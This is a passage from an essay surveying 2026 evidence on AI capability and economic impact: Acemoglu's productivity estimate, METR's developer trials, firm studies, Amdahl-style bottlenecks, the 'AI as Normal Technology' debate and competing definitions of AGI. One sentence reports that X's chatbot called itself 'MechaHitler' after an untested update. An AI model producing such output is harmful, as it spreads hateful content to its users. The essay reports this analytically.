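Mathematics has supplied the hardest such problems. No model could have copied a proof of VP ≠ VNP, because nobody had written one. Bender could reply that a formal proof is a manipulation of form, and she would have a point. Both of the AI-written proofs have versions in Lean, a proof checker that applies rules to strings of symbols without understanding them. The results of 2026 therefore don't show that language models grasp meaning, but they do show that the models, whatever they lack, can solve problems that specialists had failed to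 solve for decades.

Bender's psychological premise has a long history. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it might answer "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing, and was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender explains this "ELIZA effect" by how people understand language in general. On her account, listeners infer what the speaker was trying to convey, which requires imagining a speaker, rather than unpacking a meaning stored in the words.

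The effect is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of a chatbot, and perhaps some of the workers' evaluations that Li and colleagues collected. It can't explain results that don't depend on human impressions. Lean checks proofs mechanically, and a program passes or fails its tests regardless of who wrote it. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reported in April 2026 that AI agents could complete some coding tasks that would take people weeks.

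Bender's complaint about evidence has held up better than the rest of her argument. She objects that developers infer a general ability, such as "reasoning", from scores on a finite set of questions, and she wants much more severe tests before anyone relies on a system. Hong (2026) describes one such test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it would expect of an employee. In the spring, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) mentioned findings that AI still failed at over 95% of remote freelance projects. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's widely quoted benchmark, which compares AI systems by how long their tasks take people, is too badly designed for forecasters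 to rely on it as much as they do.

METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step up on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Language models can do difficult and useful work, at least in mathematics and software, which settles one part of this doubt. They fall short of a good employee at Epoch, but that is a much smaller failing than not working. Whether they do what their makers claim depends on the claim. Bender's article mentions Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", and a system that can't yet replace one research assistant doesn't meet that description.

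### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), accepts that AI can do useful things and asks how much they add up to. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. The estimate became the standard citation for people who expect little from AI, and he reached it by multiplying two numbers:

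productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

In the published version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) explains that this follows from Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, a small efficiency gain in one part of the economy helps the whole in proportion to that part's size.

He calculated the share of tasks, 4.6%, by multiplying two estimates. Research on which jobs language models could assist suggested that tasks worth about 20% of the economy were exposed to AI. A study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of exposed tasks within ten years.

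Acemoglu based his estimate of the cost saving on two studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant made customer-service agents 14% more productive. Acemoglu averaged these figures to get a labour saving of 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of the tasks concerned, so the total saving is about 14.4%.

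In an economy that spends $100, then, AI affects $4.60 of the spending and saves 14.4% of that, or 66 cents. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He lowered the saving to less than 0.55% to allow for harder tasks, in the draft that Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) discusses. Gross domestic product would grow somewhat more than productivity, because firms would also invest. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives that growth as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

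The arithmetic is sound, so the dispute is about the inputs, of which the 23% is the weakest. In 2024 a firm that wanted a computer-vision system usually had to pay someone to build and train it, which was worthwhile only for a large operation. Language models are available by subscription, so a firm can start using one to draft letters the same day. The 27% came from early AI assistants, which drafted text or suggested replies but could not carry out a long task.

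The table varies both, with labour at 53.5% of costs throughout.

| Share of tasks affected | Labour saving | Total cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 27% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 4.6% | 50% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 27% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| 20% (every exposed task) | 27% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 26.8% | 5.4% |
| 26% | 50% | 26.8% | 7.0% |

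No single change to the inputs raises Acemoglu's estimate enough to imply that AI will transform the economy. Assuming that AI halves the labour in every exposed task gives about half a percentage point a year, which would make for a very good decade by recent standards. The formula is only an approximation, and it becomes less reliable towards the bottom of the table.

The bottom row is close to what several economists now expect. In the Marginal Revolution post, the writer cautioned against confusing Acemoglu's 0.7% over ten years with 0.7 percentage points a year, which he thought plausible. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a median estimate of 0.68 points a year. Later in 2024, economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. These forecasts are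 up to ten times Acemoglu's, and all describe faster growth of a familiar kind.

Another criticism is that the formula leaves out the most important effects, because it counts savings on existing tasks but not the new products or faster research that AI might bring. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that productivity growth might double if more fields could make advances by using large amounts of computing power, and that Acemoglu dismisses such possibilities in a sentence. Acemoglu has asked in turn where the new tasks for people working with AI will come from, and said that nobody knows yet. AI's record in mathematics makes faster research harder to dismiss than it was in 2024, though a proof about the limits of computation does not raise this year's economic output.

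Survey data suggest that AI may already have saved as much time as Acemoglu allowed for the decade. Hamilton, in *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time*, cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that workers who use generative AI save 5.4% of their weekly hours. If a quarter of all workers used it, the saving would be about 1.4% of all hours, or roughly 0.7% of total costs. But saved time raises productivity only if people do something useful with it. Hamilton also cites a survey in which about a third of managers said they lost more than half of their saved time to low-value activity.

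### Trials with software developers

Self-reports of time saved are weak evidence, as a 2025 METR trial found. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of the trial, by Joel Becker and colleagues. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, yet the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

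Doubters have quoted the 19% slowdown ever since. The experiment was careful, but it concerns early-2025 models and people who already knew their code extremely well. Even for those models, METR's 95% confidence interval was wide, running from 2% to 39% longer. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimated that if results varied between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, those trials might find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking nearly three times as long. Mowshowitz complains in *The Three AI Pills* that doubters cite studies that were obsolete before they were published, and anyone who uses this one to measure AI in December 2026 is doing that.

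METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the original developers now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warns against posts that quote the follow-up as an 18% productivity boost.

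METR's study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

A participant in a trial of AI might have ten small tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one large job that takes twenty hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would cut his total time from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If he leaves the large job out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

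Later in the year METR ran a trial that nobody had reason to avoid, because every participant got an AI model. Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it didn't measure how either model compares with no AI. The result suggests that a trial's findings can go out of date within one or two generations of models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

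METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 is more recent but weaker evidence than the trials that compare AI with no AI. METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, because people tend to take on extra work when they use AI. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week but that the project didn't need. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

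Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged themselves in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two measures. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

If the answers are roughly right, they can be used in Acemoglu's formula. A worker who produces 1.4 times as much value in the same time needs 29% less labour per unit of value, which is almost exactly the saving Acemoglu assumed. A worker who produces twice as much needs 50% less. So for his critics, the share of tasks AI affects matters at least as much as the saving on each task.

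### From more code to more software

Programmers have taken up AI faster than almost anyone. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* gives the adoption figure in its title, and METR mentions an estimate from early 2026 that the agent Claude Code wrote about 4% of all code changes on GitHub. Usage on this scale suggests that the tools have some value to the people who use them, but it is little evidence of how much more software their employers produce.

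Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured both. They used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, covering code, project tickets and calendars. Firms adopted AI at different times, so they could compare the change at early adopters with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted it. The method relies on the two groups having followed similar trends before the early adopters began using AI.

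After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and submissions of code for review by 23%. The number of finished pieces of work rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code written and work finished to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code. Total employment at the firms did not change, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9%.

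A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found larger gains that shrank in a similar way. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

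These studies clearly show that AI makes programmers write more code. They are also the best recent evidence for doubts about AI's economic impact, because software is where AI is strongest, and even there much of the gain is lost before it reaches customers. Both studies measured firms that had added AI to their existing way of working. How quickly firms will reorganise is a separate dispute about diffusion.

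### National statistics

If AI were making a whole economy more productive, output per hour of work should eventually rise faster. In the United States, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest rate since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the quarter's actual growth of about 1.2% extended over a full year. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

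Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947. The increase of 0.8 points over the 2007–2019 rate is about what the more optimistic economists predicted from AI. But the recent period begins three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't be responsible for all of the increase, and the agents that do long tasks are much newer than ChatGPT.

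The productivity statistics don't identify causes. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports a forecast by economists and policymakers that spending on AI will bring significant productivity gains. She also suggests that the productivity surge could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month over the summer while the economy grew strongly. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Slow hiring and a falling labour share are consistent with software replacing labour, but employers can also hold back on hiring because of high interest rates or uncertainty.

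National figures are much too coarse to test Acemoglu's prediction that AI will add 0.07 points of growth a year. In early December the bureau revised its figure for the past year from 2.1% to 2.4%, a change more than four times as large as the effect he predicted. The figures could eventually disprove a prediction that AI will transform the economy by a particular date.

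## Expecting powerful AI but slow change

Some people who expect AI to transform the economy would also predict weak effects on this year's output. They think AI will become very powerful, but that people will need decades to reorganise their work around it. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They call AI normal because they think people can treat it as they have treated other powerful tools, and needn't think of it as a separate species that might escape their control.

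The label covers a description of today's AI, a prediction and a recommendation. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that large economic and social effects will take decades. They present this as their median outcome and give no probabilities.

### From new methods to changed workplaces

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, which may require firms, laws and habits to change. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation:

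| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps | Models can do a task before they can do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
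| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions, and a firm that files documents in court needs software that almost never makes up a case.

Some products also have to be used in the real world to improve. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how much driving developers could add after each improvement.

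People adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They cite a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic as an example of what can go wrong with newer methods. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which partly gave away the answer in testing.

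Their main example of slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, they say that dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who switched to electricity found that it saved them little. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and an owner who only replaced the engine kept the old layout. The large gains came when owners learned by experiment to redesign their buildings around production lines, give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them.

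Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* gives a similar figure of about fifty years between the invention of electric motors and the transformation of factory production. It also says that railways at first increased the number of horses, which were needed to carry goods between the station and the farm.

The slow electrification of factories is better evidence that reorganising work will delay AI's effects than that installing equipment will. Electrification was slow partly because it took time to build power stations and string wires, whereas anyone with a phone can use a language model today. But a hospital that buys AI still has to decide who checks its advice, who is liable for it and which jobs to redesign.

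### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A simple formula shows why a dramatic improvement in one step can make little difference to the whole:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In this formula, p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster those tasks become. Programmers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much adding processors can speed up a program.

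In a hypothetical ten-year drug programme, discovery takes 30% of the time, or three years. If AI made discovery ten times faster, discovery would take 0.3 years. The other seven years wouldn't change, so the programme would take 7.3 years, an overall speedup of 10 / 7.3, or about 1.37. Even instant discovery would only reduce the total to seven years.

The same hypothetical programme can illustrate what happens if AI also helps with later steps. Suppose three of the remaining seven years are spent recruiting patients, analysing data and preparing documents, and the other four are spent waiting to see how the drug affects people.

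| What AI speeds up | Length of the programme | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 1 |
| Discovery, ten times | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
| Discovery, without limit | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Discovery and the three years of recruitment and paperwork, ten times | 4.6 years | 2.17 |
| Everything, ten times | 1 year | 10 |

Even if AI did its part of the work instantly, that part would have to make up at least 90% of the programme for the whole to become ten times faster. Code review was a similar but milder bottleneck at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study.

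The formula measures how long each drug takes, not how many drugs reach patients or how good they are. If AI doubled the share of candidates that pass their trials by choosing better ones, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, even though each would still take 7.3 years. A bottleneck can therefore delay AI's benefits without making them small.

### Cowen's case for a slow take-off

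The economist Tyler Cowen, of George Mason University, uses a similar drug example in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025). He supposes that AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times faster, but says the rate of approval is what matters until the US drug regulator changes how it works. He says his optimism about the technology matches the weighted average of what he hears, often from people who work on it. But he guesses that AI will raise economic growth by only half a percentage point a year.

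One of his reasons is "cost disease", the tendency of less productive sectors to become a larger share of the economy. Suppose an economy spends $50 on things AI can make cheaper and $50 on things it can't. If AI makes the first group ten times cheaper, the total cost of the same goods falls from $100 to $55, a saving of 45%. Another tenfold reduction lowers the total only to $50.50, a saving of 8%. The gains would be larger if people responded by buying much more of what had become cheap. Cowen thinks that much of the slow sector is government or depends on government money, and he points to university faculty senates as an example of the slowness.

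Another reason comes from the O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In some kinds of work, the worst performer determines how well the whole team does. Cowen's example is a basketball team whose opponents keep shooting past its weakest defender. When people work with very capable AI, he expects the people to become the weak link and much of the AI's extra intelligence to go to waste.

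He also points out that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year despite enormous changes in technology, though he admits he can't fully explain why. He adds that market prices did not reflect expectations of a rapid transformation when he wrote in February 2025.

Patel asked Cowen what a farmer in 2000 BC would have thought of a prediction that growth would one day reach 2% a year. The farmer could have listed bottlenecks too. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would have agreed it would take a long time. That is a fair defence of his timing, but he thereby concedes that past growth rates don't set a permanent limit. American growth was steady while people did nearly all the thinking, so its steadiness is weaker evidence about an economy in which machines do much of it.

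Cowen's forecast is about seven times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu's estimate implies, but it is still modest. An economy that grows at 2.5% a year is about 16% larger after thirty years than one that grows at 2%. Cowen says the world would be "very different" after a few decades of this, though many people wouldn't notice much from one year to the next. The extra growth alone would hardly make the world very different, so most of the difference would have to be in how people live and work.

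His view has not changed since. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) records him saying in July 2025 that the stronger AI gets, the more everything else holds it back, from energy and regulation to "human stupidity". New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a summary of a talk in which he again forecast growth of about 2.5%. He expected AI to change jobs radically without causing mass unemployment, and to create new work running experiments and gathering data for AI.

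### The reply from the "AI 2027" team

Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) says the scenario predicts AI agents better than humans at virtually every task within two years, and an arms race between the United States and China. Later in 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the blogger Scott Alexander and his co-authors on the scenario, answered the essay.

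They argue that people are already adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, because it is general enough to fit into almost any job. A hospital has to approve a sepsis predictor, pay for it and train staff to use it, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without any of that. They cite one study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

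Kapoor and Narayanan reply that these figures count everyone who has used AI at all. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years, but trying a chatbot costs much less than buying a computer. Most people also used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first ones appeared. They also cite an American Medical Association survey that found about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

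oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons than the personal computer, and that they took off within years. She adds that surveys of adults leave out companies' use of AI through their own software and probably miss the heaviest users.

The evidence since then supports each side on a different point, because people have taken up AI quickly but organisations have been slower to benefit from it. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested in the guide that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply once curious early users had tried it, from 100 million users to only 200 million a year later. The slowdown didn't last, and by September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users. But Chen and Stratton found a gap between code written and work finished, which is what slow adaptation would look like.

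Competition might force the organisations to hurry. Alexander and his co-authors say that Kapoor and Narayanan looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones will set the pace. They cite the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions afterwards.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the guide that competition can also use up the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file five times as many motions, the lawyers are more productive but the dispute isn't settled any sooner. They think something similar happens in scientific research. Competition is also stronger in some sectors than in others. A new advertising agency can organise itself around AI from the start and take clients from older rivals. But a new hospital needs buildings, licences and patients'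 trust, and nobody can easily start a rival to a court or a tax office. The objection is therefore strong for much of the private economy but weak for the sectors that Cowen expects to change slowest.

The deepest disagreement is about whether AI can remove the bottlenecks itself. AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use each new model immediately to do AI research. If that research led to superintelligence, the companies could use it to deal with other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Alexander and his co-authors accept that factories and robots present more barriers, but think these can be overcome.

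They also dispute that learning from the real world has to be slow. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so they think self-driving cars took two decades because AI learned inefficiently from data. Future AI might need far fewer examples. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles replied that beginners seem to do many of the right things without being shown, perhaps because evolution gave them the reflexes. If so, a machine would have to learn more than a teenager does in those few months.

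Kapoor and Narayanan answer that many of the limits are, and should be, outside the AI system. No matter how well a system could design medical experiments, people would still have to decide whether to let it run large ones on human beings. Kapoor and Narayanan write that "we shouldn't and we won't" allow it.

How much AI can reduce a bottleneck depends on what the bottleneck is. If it is work, such as recruiting patients or writing up results, AI can probably do much of it, so p in the formula will not stay fixed. If it is time, such as the five years needed to measure five-year survival, AI can help only by finding an earlier sign that predicts the result. If it is permission, the outcome depends on politics, and AI that persuaded officials or voters to move faster could make a large difference. In the drug example, removing the work but not the waiting more than doubles the speed but does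 not increase it tenfold.

Slow adoption also doesn't protect against people who want to do harm. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument that AI would affect jobs slowly, citing unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. But he thought AI's usefulness for cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change, so here they argue instead that society can strengthen its defences. They think restrictions on who may have the technology would have serious drawbacks and be easy to evade.

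### Common ground, and a change of emphasis

In November 2025 the two groups set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and wrote the first draft. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived. They defined strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. This definition is stricter than the usual one for AGI.

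They also agreed that if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. Three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

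That agreement provides a way to test the normal-technology view. One commenter on AI as Normal Technology asks what could refute the view if both slow and fast adoption count as normal, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that many readers find their thesis almost tautological. But according to the Asterisk statement, strong AGI in use by 2035 would mean that their view had failed or was no longer useful. They have also said that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

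Some of the forecasts that both groups shared now look too cautious. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, AI-written proofs contradicted this forecast in November 2026, more than two years earlier. Both groups also thought AI would be unable to work alone for long periods until strong AGI arrived, but agents already do so on software tasks. So far, they have been right that people would still do most jobs.

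Kapoor and Narayanan can accept faster progress without giving up their main claim, since they predicted that AI's effects would come slowly even if its capabilities advanced rapidly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025 and interest in their essay rose, they told new supporters that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day should affect whether people agreed with them.

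Their November 2026 statement with Rishi Bommasani, which includes the two-axis chart, keeps that claim but changes the emphasis. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but say that human and organisational change will set the pace more than progress in capabilities. The 2025 essay used the obstacles mainly to explain why change would be slow. In the later statement, Kapoor and colleagues call identifying the obstacles only the "starting point" and ask which ones people could remove, for instance by replacing some drug testing with computer simulations. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, given the cars' safety record.

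In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan said they hardly discussed recursive self-improvement because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. They now put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on their list of research questions, although AI agents did badly in their early tests of open-ended research. They still doubt the usual forecasts of explosive progress, but they want early warning if they are wrong.

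### How this differs from disbelief and from the AGI-only position

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to have a large impact, but over decades. They describe themselves as enthusiastic early adopters and think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work, leaving people to control AI systems and decide how to use them. People who expect slow change can be mistaken for people who think AI doesn't work, because both predict that next year will look much like this one.

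They don't hold the AGI-only position either, because they doubt that AGI is a useful milestone. They argue that what a system can do depends partly on the world around it, including the rules and organisations that govern how people use it. They also reject superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. This is the only view they share with people who accept AGI but not superintelligence.

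Cowen thinks the bottlenecks matter more as AI improves, so his argument doesn't require AI to level off at any point. A person could expect superintelligence by 2035 and still accept his forecast of about 2.5% economic growth that year.

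## Accepting that human-level AI is near or already here

Some people expect AGI within a few years, and others think it has already arrived. They often agree about what current models can do but disagree about which achievements count as AGI. They also disagree about whether AI will keep improving at its recent pace, and whether continuing the same kind of work will give it the abilities it still lacks.

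### What counts as AGI

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It counts tasks by what people pay for them. A system that only matches the average tax adviser does not outperform tax advisers, but a system can meet the definition while failing at almost half of paid work. The definition does not specify whether nursing and plumbing count. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who quote it in a Tech Policy Press essay, complain that definitions of AGI tend to suit the finances of the people trying to build it.

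In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AI ability instead of a single threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes how they separated depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). "Emerging" AI is about as good as an unskilled person, and "competent" AI is at least as good as the median skilled adult. Higher levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

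Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a testable definition of AGI. They define it as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from human intelligence tests, and made each worth 10% of a total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
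| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, but the table shows where newer models could gain. They can't gain in mathematics, where GPT-5 already had full marks. The scores measure models against a well-educated adult, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would earn no extra credit. Full marks in knowledge and reasoning would raise GPT-5's total only to 61%. Vision has probably improved too, since newer models can operate ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen. A model that was perfect at everything except storing long-term memories would score 90%.

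In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting all abilities equally. He doubts that a system that can't retain new information should count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere, and equal weights penalize that failing no more than slowness. A person who formed no new memories could converse well for an afternoon but couldn't hold most jobs.

Others set the threshold so low that AI passed it years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". The first large language models were barely articulate, but they were general, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman only at a narrow task. He argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model trained to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. In 2023,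 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced that AGI had arrived.

### One system under four definitions

An AI system could prove famous theorems, write good software and draft contracts, and still not learn on the job. If a manager corrected it on Monday, it would repeat the mistake on Tuesday unless somebody added the correction to its instructions.

| Definition | Is the system AGI? | What the answer depends on |
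|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | How much paid work requires experience that people gain by doing it |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Superhuman at mathematics; "emerging" or perhaps "competent" as a general system | How heavily the ability to learn new skills counts |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, 90% at most | Its zero for storing memories |
| Agüera y Arcas | Yes, as were much weaker systems | Whether it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks |

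The theorems make almost no difference to these answers. Pure mathematics is a tiny part of paid work, and under DeepMind's levels the theorems add depth in one field but not breadth. A person can therefore be amazed that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still deny that AGI exists. Hendrycks and colleagues published their test a year before the proof, so this denial doesn't necessarily depend on raising the standard afterward.

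AI models are uneven even at work that computers can check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the results of GPT-6 Astra, which at the time had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The model set a record in mathematics but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

### The September 2026 declarations

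OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that his other remarks were more cautious. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He described it instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

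Jensen Huang was less cautious, writing "AGI has arrived" in a post on X that pointed to Astra, according to Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. He had already said much the same in March. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out his commercial interest in its headline. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors and has 400,000 more coming, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang's interest in selling chips is a good reason not to treat his post as evidence, though it doesn't make the post false.

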